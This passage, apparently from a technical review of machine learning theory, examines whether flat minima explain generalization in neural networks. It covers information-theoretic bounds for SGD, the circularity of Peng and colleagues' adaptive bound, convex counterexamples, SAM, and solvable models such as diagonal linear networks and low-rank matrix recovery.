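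gap ≤ √[(R²/n) · E[(W − W̄)ᵀΣ⁻¹(W − W̄)]] + trace(ΣH)/2,

where W̄ is the average of the final weights across training sets and runs. Ideally, the noise is large along flat directions, where it costs little, and small along sharp ones.

Suppose a network has two weights, a loss between 0 and 1, and 2,500 training examples. The loss has a curvature of 100 along the first weight, whose final value has a variance of 0.01 from run to run. For the second weight, the curvature and variance are both 1. If the noise is equal in both directions, the best bound is about 0.33. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.019 in the sharp direction and 0.19 in the flat one, the bound falls to 0.11.

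This version also meets part of the rescaling objection, because we can rescale the noise along with the weights of every run.

The bound is hard to estimate because W̄ and the best Σ depend on how the final weights vary over all possible runs. For a million weights, Σ has about 500 billion free entries, and each extra sample of W requires training another network, ideally on new data. Peng and colleagues trained six networks per setting, each on a sixth of the training data.

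Choosing Σ from so few samples is prone to overfitting. Six networks vary only within a subspace of at most six dimensions. In every other direction the observed variance is zero, so noise there seems to have no benefit, and the minimization reduces it almost to zero. Suppose the trained networks in the two-weight example happened to differ only along the flat direction. As the noise in the sharp direction went to zero, the estimated bound would approach 0.07, but the true bound would go to infinity because other runs do vary in that direction.

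A second problem, besides this bias, is that the same Σ must be used for every run, although different runs may have different sharp directions. To avoid both problems, Peng and colleagues developed a bound that adapts the perturbation to each run. For comparison, they evaluated the bound of Neu and colleagues with equal noise in all directions.

### The batch-size test

Peng and colleagues tested whether Wang and Mao's bound tracks the generalization gap as flatness changes. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes and learning rates, both of which earlier work had linked to flatness. They measured the gap in cross-entropy, capped to keep it bounded, and excluded networks with training accuracy below 95%.

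As the batch size fell, the true gap fell but the bound rose. The flatness term followed the gap to some extent, so the trajectory term caused the wrong trend. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because the trajectory term measures flatness only indirectly. It depends on the gradient variance, which approximates the trace of the Hessian only under extra conditions, such as a loss near zero.

The optimized formula suggests a more direct explanation. Suppose we halve the batch size and keep the learning rate and the number of passes over the data fixed. The number of steps T doubles. The variance of each batch gradient also roughly doubles, and G sums it over twice as many steps, so G quadruples. T · G is then eight times as large, and the bound doubles if the trace stays the same. To keep the bound from rising, the trace would have to fall to an eighth of its value.

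A comparison with the bound of Neu and colleagues that uses only the final weights supports this explanation. Its trajectory term was about a hundredth the size of Wang and Mao's and hardly changed with batch size. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference in size to gradients that partly cancel during training. Wang and Mao's bound includes the cancelled parts, whereas the final-weights bound adds up the steps first. At large learning rates, adding up the steps first was enough to give the whole bound the right trend with batch size.

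Wang and Mao's bound is still valid, because an upper bound can rise while the generalization gap falls. But a flatness term in a bound is poor evidence that flatness explains generalization. In this bound, lower curvature improves the guarantee only if the gradient noise doesn't grow by more than the curvature falls, and smaller batches change both. The flatness term alone tracked the gap better than the full bound did, but this is a correlation from one set of experiments, and the theorem doesn't predict it.

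Even that correlation depends on leaving out the population curvature, which the original formula subtracts. When Peng and colleagues put it back, they found that the trace for the population loss was orders of magnitude larger than the trace for the training loss. This made the flatness term negative, so increasing the noise would have pushed the supposed upper bound on the gap to minus infinity.

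They blame the quadratic approximation, which is plausible because the bound requires so much noise. In their batch-size experiments, the best noise variance averaged about 0.000015 per step. Over 10,000 steps, that adds up to a standard deviation of about 0.4 on every weight, probably far beyond the region where second derivatives describe the loss surface. Taking the absolute value of the difference in traces kept the term positive but loosened the bound. With this change, the flatness term also moved in the wrong direction when batches were large or learning rates were small.

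## A mutual-information bound that adapts to each training run

Earlier mutual-information bounds for SGD perturb every training run with the same kind of noise. Peng and colleagues instead let the perturbation depend on the whole run, including the training data, the choice of batches, the path of the weights and the final Hessian. They call the perturbed run an "omniscient trajectory". It exists only in the proof, so it doesn't matter that no real algorithm could follow it. In their experiments, the new bound was only a few percent above the measured generalization gap, mostly because one of its terms is, in effect, a measurement of that gap.

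### One perturbation per run

The improvement rests on a simple inequality. If a cost f depends on a random run X and on a choice A, then

E[min f(X; A)] ≤ min E[f(X; A)],

where both minima are over A. Suppose one perturbation costs 1 in half of all runs and 5 in the other half, and another costs 5 and 1. If we have to use one of them for every run, the average cost is 3. If we can choose run by run, it is 1.

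Choosing the noise covariance separately for each run also avoids the bias of fitting one covariance to a few trained networks, because we can minimize the objective for each network and average the results.

The proof compares three sets of final weights:

- W, where the real run ends;
- W + v, where the shift v can be any function of the run;
- W + v + ξ, where ξ is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each weight.

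Xu and Raginsky's bound applies to the noisy weights, and the proof then works back to the real ones. The result, Peng and colleagues' first theorem, has three terms. The trajectory term limits the gap of the noisy weights through the information they carry. The flatness term corrects for the noise:

E[L(W + v + ξ) − L(W + v)] − E[R(W + v + ξ) − R(W + v)].

The penalty term corrects for the shift:

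E[L(W + v) − L(W)] − E[R(W + v) − R(W)].

The theorem lets us spread the shift over the training steps in any way, and a good choice removes much of the looseness in Wang and Mao's bound for SGD. Suppose a run has two steps, and along some direction the first deviates from its average by 3 and the second by −1. The trajectory term depends on the number of steps times the sum of the squared deviations, which is 2 · (9 + 1) = 20. Shifting the first step by −2 and the second by 2 makes both deviations 1 without changing the final weights. The product then falls to 2 · (1 + 1) = 4, the square of the total deviation.

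With the best spread, and with all runs starting from the same weights, the trajectory term is

(R/(σ√n)) · √E‖W − W̄ + v‖².

Here W̄ is again the average of the final weights across runs, and R without an argument is the constant from Xu and Raginsky's bound. The shift may depend on the training data, but if the shifted weights are always close to W̄, a little noise hides the remaining differences. Setting v to zero recovers the final-weights bound of Neu and colleagues, with equal noise in every direction.

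### A shift along the flat directions

Moving every run all the way to W̄ would remove all the information, but it might also change the loss a great deal. Peng and colleagues therefore choose v for each run by minimizing

λC · ‖W − W̄ + v‖² + vᵀJ + ½vᵀHv.

The first part rewards a shift towards W̄, and the other two approximate its effect on the penalty term. In the version they test, H is the Hessian of the training loss at W, and J is the gradient of the training loss minus that of the population loss. C is a scale that depends on the curvature and the number of examples. λ is a positive number that the user picks, and a larger λ puts more weight on removing information. (Since λ has this meaning here, h will stand for a curvature.)

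Setting the derivative to zero gives the shift. If we leave J aside, the deviation of W from W̄ along a direction with curvature h shrinks to the fraction

h/(h + 2λC)

of its original size. This is the same expression as in the soft rank, with 2λC in place of the weight decay. With C = ½, the fractions are as follows.

| λ | Deviation left at curvature 1 | Deviation left at curvature 100 |
|---|---|---|
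| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 10⁹ | 0.0000001% | 0.00001% |

At λ = 1, the shift follows the idea behind the bound. It moves the weights along the flat direction, where the loss changes little, and barely moves them along the sharp one. At λ = 10⁹, it cancels almost all of the deviation in both directions.

Peng and colleagues' second theorem inserts this shift into the bound and picks the best noise level. If M is the average squared length of the deviation that remains, the trajectory and flatness terms combine into

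(3/2) · (R² · M · trace/n)^(1/3),

apart from a remainder from the Taylor expansion. The trace is that of the training Hessian minus the population Hessian at the shifted weights. The penalty term comes on top.

### Spread along flat and sharp directions

Peng and colleagues conclude from the second theorem that the gap is small when the final weights vary between runs mainly along flat directions. A short calculation supports this. Suppose λ is large, so that v is almost exactly W̄ − W, and that training reaches a minimum. Write u = W − W̄ for the deviation, and H_L and H_R for the Hessians of the training and population losses. Moving from W to W̄ raises the training loss by about ½uᵀH_Lu. It lowers the population loss by ½uᵀH_Ru on average, since u averages to zero and the gradient at the fixed point W̄ therefore drops out. The penalty term is then about

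½ · E[uᵀ(H_L + H_R)u].

Suppose both surfaces have curvature 100 along the sharp direction and 1 along the flat one, and the weights have variance 0.0001 along the sharp direction and 0.01 along the flat one. Then this comes to 100 × 0.0001 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.02. Swapping the two variances raises it to about 1.

Peng and colleagues' own approximation is wrong in general because it weights the deviations by differences between the two Hessians instead of their sum. In the earlier example of a valley tilted by sampling noise, both surfaces have the same curvature, so the differences vanish and the leading term is zero, but the generalization gap is positive. Their derivation drops the correlation between u and the training gradient at W̄. That correlation reflects how the weights fit sampling noise in the training set, which is the overfitting the bound should measure.

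Even the corrected formula doesn't imply that flatter minima generalize better. If the weights vary by the same amount, lower curvature gives a smaller gap. But in the tilted valley, lower curvature also lets the weights vary more, so the flatter valley has the larger gap. With many weights, the same calculation gives the penalty in the Takeuchi criterion.

### Results on CIFAR-10

As in their test of Wang and Mao's bound, Peng and colleagues trained six ResNet-18 networks for each setting, from the same initial weights and for 200 passes. They trained with ordinary cross-entropy but capped the loss at 12 · ln 10 ≈ 27.6 when measuring the gap and the bound. They computed the bound with λ = 1, 1,000 and 10⁹.

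Wang and Mao's earlier bound rose as smaller batches reduced the generalization gap, but the new bound, with λ = 10⁹, rose and fell with the gap as batch size and learning rate changed. Peng and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, the fraction of wrong labels, the network's width and depth, and the weight decay. With large λ, the bound again rose and fell with the gap, whereas some earlier bounds did not reflect the improvement from stronger weight decay. Results were similar for two-layer networks on MNIST.

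Most of the numerical improvement came from the trajectory term, which was of order 1 in Wang and Mao's bound, 0.01 in the final-weights bound and 10⁻⁸ in the new one. The new bound also needs much less noise. Over 10,000 training steps, the reported noise levels add up to a standard deviation of about 0.05 per weight at λ = 1 and 0.001 at λ = 10⁹, compared with 0.4 for Wang and Mao's bound. A second-order approximation to the effect of the noise is much more believable at 0.001 than at 0.4.

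The trajectory term now changed in the same direction as the gap when the batch size varied, but it still rose with the learning rate while the gap fell. Peng and colleagues suggest that larger steps make the final weights vary more from run to run, and that this outweighs the effect of lower curvature. The batch size barely affected that variation, so the change in curvature could dominate when the batch size varied. The mismatch for the learning rate barely affected the overall bound, because the penalty term made up nearly all of it and the trajectory and flatness terms together contributed almost nothing.

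### Why the bound is so tight

The penalty term becomes the generalization gap itself as λ grows. The shift then approaches W̄ − W, so the shifted weights are W̄ in every run. They carry no information about the training set, and the trajectory term vanishes. The penalty term is

E[L(W̄) − L(W)] − E[R(W̄) − R(W)] = E[R(W) − L(W)] + E[L(W̄)] − R(W̄).

Since W̄ is a fixed point that doesn't depend on the training set, its average training loss equals its population loss. The last two terms therefore cancel, leaving E[R(W) − L(W)], which is the gap. So in the limit, the bound equals the gap and the theorem is trivially true.

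The experiments come very close to this limit. The capped loss gives R ≈ 13.8, and by Peng and colleagues' count each network had 10,000 training examples. If the trace of the Hessian is 100, C is about 1.9, and at λ = 10⁹ even a direction with curvature 100 keeps less than 0.000003% of its deviation. The shifted weights are therefore almost equal to the average weights. The shift no longer favours flat directions over sharp ones, so flatness barely affects the bound.

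Estimating W̄ from a handful of networks makes little difference here. For each network, Peng and colleagues use the average of the other five. If the penalty term also uses that average, it equals the network's measured gap plus the difference between the average's loss on that network's training set and the average's loss on the test set. The other five networks weren't trained on that training set, so both losses are measured on fresh data and their difference is zero on average. Sampling error in this difference could easily account for a few percent.

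Peng and colleagues' observations are consistent with the large-λ bound being a restatement of the gap, though they don't describe it that way. They report that the trajectory and flatness terms nearly vanish and that the penalty term relies heavily on population gradients, and they call this reliance the bound's major limitation. In their conclusion, they also say that the most information-theoretic parts of the bound vanish.

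An experiment in their appendix provides even stronger evidence. They multiplied the weights of trained two-layer networks by various factors and computed a cross-entropy that counts only correctly classified examples. This modified loss can be lower on the test set than on the training set, because a misclassified example contributes zero. At some scales the gap between test and training loss was negative, and the bound fell below zero with it. The trajectory term is a square root, so it can't be negative, but a penalty term that equals the gap could take the bound below zero.

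Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, had already warned of this circularity. They note that if one keeps the signs of the loss differences, the decomposition returns the original gap when the perturbed algorithm outputs a fixed point or the noise is extremely large. Unlike Peng and colleagues, who keep the signs, they avoid the problem by taking absolute values of the two loss differences, so that a rise in the training loss can't offset a rise in the population loss.

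The second theorem is still valid, and at moderate λ it isn't entirely circular. In the tilted valley, ignoring J, the penalty term contains a fraction 2λC/(h + 2λC) of the gap along each direction, and mutual information bounds only the rest. With C = ½ and λ = 1, that fraction is half along a direction with curvature 1 and 1% along a direction with curvature 100. But the close agreement that Peng and colleagues emphasize is at large λ, where almost the whole gap is measured and included in the penalty term. The agreement across batch sizes, label noise and weight decay therefore isn't evidence that flatness explains the gap.

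### Why it can't replace held-out data

To certify a trained network, a bound has to limit the population loss using only the training data and quantities fixed in advance. But the penalty term here contains R(W), the population loss itself. Peng and colleagues use a validation set to choose the shift and a test set to evaluate the penalty. With that test set, they could estimate R(W) − L(W) directly, without training six networks or computing a Hessian.

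One could choose the shift using training data alone, by replacing J with the training gradient. But early experiments on CIFAR-10 indicated that the population gradient was necessary for a tight bound, and the penalty would still contain population losses.

In their appendix on limitations, Peng and colleagues argue that all such bounds depend on the population loss, at least implicitly, because the proof has to return from the perturbed run to the real one. Earlier authors dropped the population part by assuming that noise doesn't lower the average population loss. The corresponding assumption about the shift would be that W̄ has at least as high a population loss as a typical W, but in an ordinary valley its population loss is lower. In the tilted valley with curvature 1 and a tilt of 0.1, moving to W̄ raises the training loss by 0.005 and lowers the population loss by 0.005, which together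 make up the gap of 0.01. Without the population part, the supposed upper bound would be 0.005, half the true gap.

### Convex problems that defeat information bounds

Bounds are hard to test on deep networks because nobody knows in advance how well the networks should generalize. The achievable rates are known for stochastic convex optimization, where the loss on each example is a convex function of the weights, so a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If the weights stay within a ball of fixed size and the slope of the loss is limited, suitably tuned gradient descent gets within order 1/√n of the lowest possible population loss, however many weights there are. Its generalization gap shrinks at the same rate.

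Haghifam and colleagues constructed problems of this kind on which mutual-information bounds do not shrink at all. Every example is a long list of random bits, with one weight for each position. The loss makes gradient descent move a weight a fixed distance if its position is 0 in every training example, and keep it close to zero otherwise. The final weights therefore reveal which positions are 0 throughout the training set. These positions distinguish training examples from fresh ones, because a fresh example is very unlikely to be 0 at all of them.

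With 20 training examples, for instance, the construction uses 800 steps of size 0.005 and about 629 million weights. About 600 positions are 0 in every training example, and gradient descent moves each of their weights by 0.005. Hiding this pattern would take noise of a similar size in each weight. But with so many weights, noise of only 0.00004 per weight has a total length of about 1, the radius of the ball, and changes the loss substantially. As n grows, any noise level either leaves too much information or changes the loss too much. The bound therefore stays above a positive constant, while the true gap shrinks like 1/√n.

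This holds even if one picks the noise level with full knowledge of the data distribution. PAC-Bayes bounds that add Gaussian noise to the final weights also fail on the same construction. The construction covers noise of equal size in all directions, and Peng and colleagues say they don't know whether noise shaped to the loss surface would be enough to avoid the problem.

One might suspect that gradient descent is simply a wasteful algorithm that stores more than it needs. Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, rules this out for ordinary mutual information. For any algorithm that learns to accuracy ε from m examples, there is a data distribution on which the weights carry at least on the order of

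d/(ε⁵m⁶)

units of information, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of weights. For an algorithm with the best rate, ε ≈ 1/√m, Xu and Raginsky's bound is then at least about √d/m^(9/4). If d = m⁵, this grows with the number of examples while the true error shrinks. Adding noise doesn't help, because noise strong enough to erase the information also ruins the accuracy.

Livni's construction needs only the loss ‖w − z‖², where the task is to estimate the mean of random vectors. A good estimate can reveal the data behind it. For example, suppose W is the average of 100 vectors, each with a million entries that are +0.001 or −0.001 at random. The inner product of W with one of these vectors is about 0.01, while with a fresh vector it is typically within 0.0001 of zero. Anyone who has W can therefore tell which vectors went into it. W still generalizes well, since its loss on fresh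 vectors is only 0.02 above its loss on the training vectors, and the loss on a single vector is about 1.

The weights can contain many bits of information about the training set without revealing many examples, since a single example with d random binary entries already contains d bits. Steinke and Zakynthinou's conditional mutual information avoids this problem by measuring only which examples were used for training. One draws n pairs of examples and flips a coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training set. The measure is the information that the weights carry about the coin flips, given both members of every pair, so each training example can contribute at most one bit.

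*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) proved that this doesn't fix the bounds. For suitable convex problems, every algorithm with accuracy ε has a conditional mutual information of at least order 1/ε² on some data distribution. The best algorithms need about 1/ε² examples, so the information per example stays constant, and so does the bound. If the loss also curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the information and the number of examples both drop to order 1/ε, and the bound still stays constant. The proof yields an adversary that can identify a constant fraction of the training examples, so in these problems, learning from as few examples as possible requires memorizing many of them.

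### Recovering the 1/√n rate

All these bounds limit the gap by multiplying the information by a constant for the range or variation of the loss. Wang and Mao (2023), in *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, identify this constant as the source of the failure, because it doesn't shrink as n grows. They replace it with a measure of stability, which is how much the loss changes when one training example is replaced and the algorithm runs again. For a stable algorithm this change shrinks as n grows, so the bound can approach zero even if the information per example doesn't. Their method resolves the counterexample of Haghifam and colleagues.

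Peng and colleagues reach the same rate with an adaptive shift. They treat the training examples one at a time. For example i, they hold all the others fixed and shift the final weights to the average they would have over all possible replacements for example i. Once we know the other examples, this average reveals nothing about example i, so the information term is exactly zero. Only the penalty is left. If the slope of the loss is at most K, moving the weights by a distance r changes any loss by at most K · r, and so

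gap ≤ 2K · (average distance from W to the shifted weights).

That distance is at most the average distance between the final weights of two runs whose training sets differ in one example. An existing stability theorem by Bassily and colleagues limits it for gradient descent. With T steps of size η, the result is

gap ≤ 8K²η√T + 8K²ηT/n.

Taking about n² steps of size about n^(−3/2) makes both terms of order 1/√n. In the example with 100 vectors, replacing one vector moves the average by about 0.01. K is at most 4, so the bound is 2 · 4 · 0.01 = 0.08, while the true gap is 0.02. The bound is useful even though the weights reveal every training vector.

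The penalty term again equals the gap before the step that uses the slope, for the same reason as at large λ. The convex argument is informative because the stability theorem then limits the penalty in advance, without test data. Neither mutual information nor flatness contributes to the final number, which includes no curvature. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they recover a stability argument, and they aren't sure their technique is essential to the improvement.

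In their abstract, Peng and colleagues describe the result as a way around the trade-off between memorization and generalization. The result is consistent with the lower bounds because accurate algorithms still memorize, but their weights lie close to other weights that contain little information about any one example. Computing those other weights requires averaging over the unknown data distribution, so no real learning algorithm could output them.

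Peng and colleagues also extend the argument beyond stable algorithms. They show that the gap is at most of order ε + 1/√n for any algorithm that comes within about ε of both the lowest possible population loss and the lowest training loss. But this assumes that the population loss is nearly optimal, which is most of what a generalization bound should establish. For deep networks, a version of the convex argument would need a limit, known before training, on how far one training example can move the final weights or on how much that movement changes the loss, but Peng and colleagues measure the penalty instead.

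## Solvable models: when the flattest solutions generalize and when they do not

In a few simple models, researchers can work out exactly which solutions are flattest and how well they do on new data. Some of these results support the link between flatness and generalization, and others contradict it. The difference depends largely on whether a hidden unit can respond to only one training example.

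### A linear model in which the best measure depends on the data

A diagonal linear network predicts Σ βᵢxᵢ, where each coefficient βᵢ is a product of two weights, uᵢvᵢ. Andriushchenko and colleagues study it because the properties that help such a model generalize are well known. A small sum of absolute coefficients is a good sign of generalization if most of the true coefficients are zero, but a small largest absolute coefficient is a better sign if the true coefficients are all of similar size.

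If the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same scale, the Hessian at a minimum splits into one small block per coefficient. Up to a constant factor, its trace is Σ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²) and its top eigenvalue is the largest uᵢ² + vᵢ². Both change under rescaling. Perturbing uᵢ in proportion to √(|uᵢ|/|vᵢ|) and vᵢ in proportion to √(|vᵢ|/|uᵢ|) prevents this. The contribution of uᵢ to the trace becomes vᵢ² · |uᵢ|/|vᵢ| = |βᵢ|, and vᵢ contributes the same amount. For small perturbations, average-case adaptive sharpness is then proportional to Σ|βᵢ|, and worst-case adaptive sharpness to the largest |βᵢ|. The more usual choice, perturbing each weight in proportion to its own size, gives Σβᵢ² and the largest βᵢ².

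| Coefficients | Average case, Σ\|βᵢ\| | Worst case, largest \|βᵢ\| | Average case with the usual scaling, Σβᵢ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 2 | ½ | 1 |

The sparse solution is flatter by the first measure, the dense one is flatter by the second, and the two are equally flat by the third. Whether the flatter solution by a given measure is also the better one depends on whether the true coefficients are sparse or dense, which can't be determined from the loss surface.

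The assumption that the input coordinates are exactly uncorrelated can hold only if there are at least as many examples as coordinates, and then only one set of coefficients fits the data. With fewer examples, the average-case formula still holds if all coordinates have the same scale, but the worst-case formula becomes an approximation.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 of these networks on a task with 200 coefficients, 90% of them zero. The average-case measure that suits sparse problems had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the test loss. Average-case and worst-case sharpness could rank the networks in opposite orders. Choosing a good measure therefore required knowing something about the true coefficients, in this case that most were zero, and even then the prediction was imperfect.

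### Networks that memorize at the flattest minimum

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, ask whether the very flattest interpolators generalize. Their inputs are lists of d random signs, +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two signs. The other signs are irrelevant. They use squared loss and measure sharpness by the trace, which for an interpolator f is

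trace(H) = (2/n) · Σ ‖∇f‖², summing over the training examples.

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units with biases, each squared gradient length is at least 2√(d + 1), so no interpolator can have a trace below 4√(d + 1), which is about 22.3 for d = 30. Two very different networks reach this minimum.

- One has four hidden units, ReLU(±x₁ ± x₂ − 1). Each is active for exactly one combination of the first two signs, so the network can give the right answer on every input.
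- The other has a unit ReLU(z·x − (d − 1)) for every training input z. The product z·z is d, while any other list of signs gives at most d − 2. Each unit is therefore active on its own training example and nowhere else.

In both networks, exactly one unit is active on each training example, and the gradients have the same length once the two layers are suitably balanced. But the second network outputs 0 on every input outside the training set, so with d = 30 and 100 training examples, it is correct on only 100 of about a billion possible inputs.

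The top eigenvalue, λ_max, is an even worse guide to generalization here. In the memorizing network, different examples affect different weights, so λ_max is only 0.22. In the four-unit network, about 25 examples share each unit, their curvatures add up, and λ_max is at least 2.8.

Removing the biases changes the result. A unit ReLU(w·x) that is inactive at x is active at −x, unless w·x is zero, so it is active on about half of all inputs. With enough examples, it can't be active on only one of them. Wen and colleagues prove that once n exceeds a constant times d · log d, every flattest interpolator without biases generalizes, with a population loss of order d/n up to logarithmic factors.

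They then trained networks with SAM on 100 examples with d = 30, using one example per batch. They also tried simplified batch normalization, which divides each unit's output by its typical size over the training set, and simplified layer normalization, which divides each example's outputs by their overall length.

| Network | Do all the flattest interpolators generalize? | Did SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
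| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Batch normalization | Yes, for suitable training sets | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Layer normalization | No | Yes |

In the network with biases, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but it generalized much worse. SAM's performance began to decline after 4,000 passes over the data. With layer normalization, SAM generalized almost perfectly even though an equally flat memorizing network exists. Low sharpness alone can't explain that success, so something else about how SAM trains must have led it to a solution that generalizes.

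### Flat minima that fail in convex problems

One might blame these failures on the complicated loss surfaces of neural networks. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, show that flat minima can fail even when the loss is smooth and convex. As in the convex problems that defeat mutual-information bounds, each example is a long list of random bits, here 2ⁿ of them for n training examples. There is one weight wᵢ per bit zᵢ and one extra weight v, and the loss is

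½ · max(√(Σ zᵢwᵢ² + v²) − ρ, 0)².

Setting all the weights to zero gives zero loss on every possible example, and so does any point within a distance ρ of zero. The all-zero solution is flat and generalizes perfectly.

With 2ⁿ positions, there is about a 63% chance that at least one bit is 0 in all n training examples. The training loss then doesn't depend on that bit's weight. If we set the weight to 1, the training loss has exactly the same shape around the new point as around zero, so the Hessian and the perturbation measures without weight scaling are the same for both solutions. But half of all fresh examples have a 1 in that position, and the new solution's population loss is (1 − ρ)²/4. The point with v = ρ and all other weights zero has zero population loss, but it is a sharp minimum because it lies on the edge of the flat region, where the loss rises as soon as v increases.

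A training method might still avoid the bad flat minima. Schliserman and colleagues therefore analyse gradient descent on the worst-case loss within a radius r, which is the method that SAM approximates. They prove that it reaches a flat minimum for suitable settings, but that its population loss can be of order

η²(r − ρ)²T

after T steps of size η. Their construction contains T copies of a problem like the one above. Each step moves the weights a little towards a bad minimum in a new copy, and the small movements add up.

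SAM replaces the search for the worst perturbation with a single step of length r along the gradient. This can lead it to a sharp minimum even when a flat one exists. In problems without a flat region (ρ = 0), its population loss can be of order η²r²T. With a constant step size, this quantity does not shrink as T grows if r is at least about 1/√T, which is 0.01 for 10,000 steps. Well-tuned gradient descent and SGD reach a population loss of order 1/n on smooth convex problems of this kind.

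These worst-case constructions need at least 2ⁿ weights (over a million for just 20 examples), a specially designed loss and particular training settings. Schliserman and colleagues also prove that, after n steps of a suitable size, SAM's population loss is at most of order 1/n + r²n if r exceeds ρ by at most about 1/√n. A radius of about 1/n is therefore harmless. The results rule out a general theorem that seeking flat minima improves generalization, but they don't show that SAM does harm in ordinary use.

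### Hidden units that are rarely active

Flatness can also help in principle but need far too much data. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, study networks with one hidden ReLU layer, squared loss and inputs spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. They call a network flat if λ_max is at most 2/η, the stability limit for gradient descent with step size η. They prove that every flat network satisfies

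Σ |aₖ| · ‖wₖ‖ · g(tₖ) ≤ 1/η − ½ + 2√(2L),

where L is the training loss, wₖ holds the input weights of unit k, and aₖ is its output weight. The unit switches on at a flat boundary, and tₖ is the distance of that boundary from the centre of the ball.

Without the factor g, this would limit the total size of the weights, which is known to ensure generalization. But g(t) is roughly (1 − |t|)^(d+2), so it is tiny for units that are active only near the edge. For a unit whose activation boundary is halfway out, g is about 1/8 in one dimension and 1/4,096 in ten, up to constants. In ten dimensions, such a unit can be thousands of times larger than a central one and still count the same toward the limit. Few training examples activate it, so it adds little curvature. A high-dimensional ball has room for exponentially many separate caps near its surface, and a flat network can fit noise in many of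 them. Liang and colleagues call this "neural shattering".

The generalization gap of flat networks in d dimensions goes to zero as the number of samples n grows, at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)), but for the worst flat networks it shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). For networks with small weights, such as those that minimize a loss with weight decay, the gap shrinks like n^(−1/4) in any dimension. At these rates, halving the gap takes 16 times as much data for networks with small weights, and at least 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times as much for the worst flat networks in 99 dimensions.

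Gradient descent does find such solutions. Liang and colleagues trained 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy samples of a linear function in ten dimensions. With a large step size of 0.9, each unit was active on at most about 10% of the data, and the mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the variance of the noise. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, all units stayed active and the error was 0.055. The comparison changes both the step size and the weight decay, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. Still, it confirms that a network can be flat, shattered and badly overfitted at the same time.

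Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, extend the analysis beyond evenly spread inputs, which are unlike most real data. If the inputs lie on a few m-dimensional balls within a larger space, the generalization gap of flat networks shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)), whatever the dimension of the larger space. This could help explain why flatness works better on structured data. The guarantee is still weak, since halving the bound for m = 10 takes about 17 million times as much data.

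The guarantee weakens as the inputs concentrate near the surface of a sphere. On the sphere itself, some flat networks fit the training labels perfectly without generalizing. A plane can separate any training point on a sphere from all the others, so a single unit can isolate that point. The vectors of +1s and −1s that Wen and colleagues use as inputs also lie on a sphere.

### Low-rank matrices

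The clearest positive results come from matrix recovery. *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* (Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) considers a hidden matrix M of low rank r, meaning that M is a sum of r matrices, each the product of a column and a row. The learner is given some linear measurements of M and fits a product LRᵀ whose factors may have many more columns than the r needed. Many such products fit the measurements, but most of them differ from M.

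If the learner sees every entry of a square matrix, the trace of the Hessian at a minimum is proportional to ‖L‖² + ‖R‖². Across all factorizations of the same matrix, the smallest value of this sum is twice the sum of the matrix's singular values. The diagonal linear network has the same structure, since u² + v² is at least 2|uv|. Minimizing the sum of singular values is a standard way to find low-rank matrices, just as minimizing the sum of absolute coefficients is a standard way to find sparse vectors.

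With random Gaussian measurements, flat solutions minimize a slightly reweighted version of this sum. Ding and colleagues prove that, with high probability, these solutions recover M exactly if the number of measurements exceeds a constant times r times the larger side of the matrix. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 5 has a million entries but only about 10,000 degrees of freedom, so on the order of 10,000 measurements are enough. No method can do much better in general.

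They prove exact recovery in several related problems, including one where some of the matrix entries are corrupted and another where the model is a network with one hidden layer, units that compute (w·x)², and fixed output weights. Such a unit responds to almost every input, so it can't isolate one example as a ReLU unit can. When the learner sees only some individual entries of M, they prove only approximate recovery, and the proof requires more entries than standard methods do. Their experiments suggest that flat solutions recover M exactly in this case too.

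### The flattest interpolators with Gaussian inputs

Vardhan and colleagues extend the positive results to ReLU and other activation functions. They take n = d examples with Gaussian inputs and labels that depend on only a few directions. The network has no biases and at least n hidden units. Let c be the degree of the activation function, which is 1 for ReLU and 2 for squaring. If we scale every unit's input weights to length 1 and call its output weight aⱼ, the trace after the best possible rescaling is roughly

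d^(c/(c+1)) · Σ |aⱼ|^(2c/(c+1)).

For ReLU this is √d · Σ|aⱼ|, so flatness again corresponds to a small sum of absolute coefficients.

At the flattest ReLU interpolators, Σ|aⱼ| is of order 1. If the hidden units all point away from the few directions that matter, their outputs are almost unrelated to the labels, and the network can fit the labels only with much larger output weights. For ReLU, Σ|aⱼ| then rises to order √n, which produces the √n gap in sharpness mentioned earlier. For other activation functions, the factor is about n^(c/(c+1)). With 10,000 examples, that is roughly 100 for ReLU and 460 for squaring, up to constants.

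Other kinds of bad interpolator might still be among the flattest. To rule them out, Vardhan and colleagues assume that a network of the same type can approximate the true labels very closely and that the labels contain very little noise. Under these assumptions, they prove that the population loss of a flattest interpolator goes to zero as n grows.

The noise condition is severe. With m hidden units and n examples, the noise must be somewhat smaller than 1/√(mn), which is about 0.00007 for 20,000 units, 10,000 examples and labels of typical size 1. With much more noise, fitting it makes every interpolator about as sharp as the bad ones.

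The experiments fixed hidden weights with varying alignment to the true directions and then computed the flattest output weights. Flatter solutions generalized better for most combinations of activation and task. The exception among the standard tasks was ReLU with labels that depended on a single direction, where the flattest solution had a high population loss.

### Why the positive and negative results are compatible

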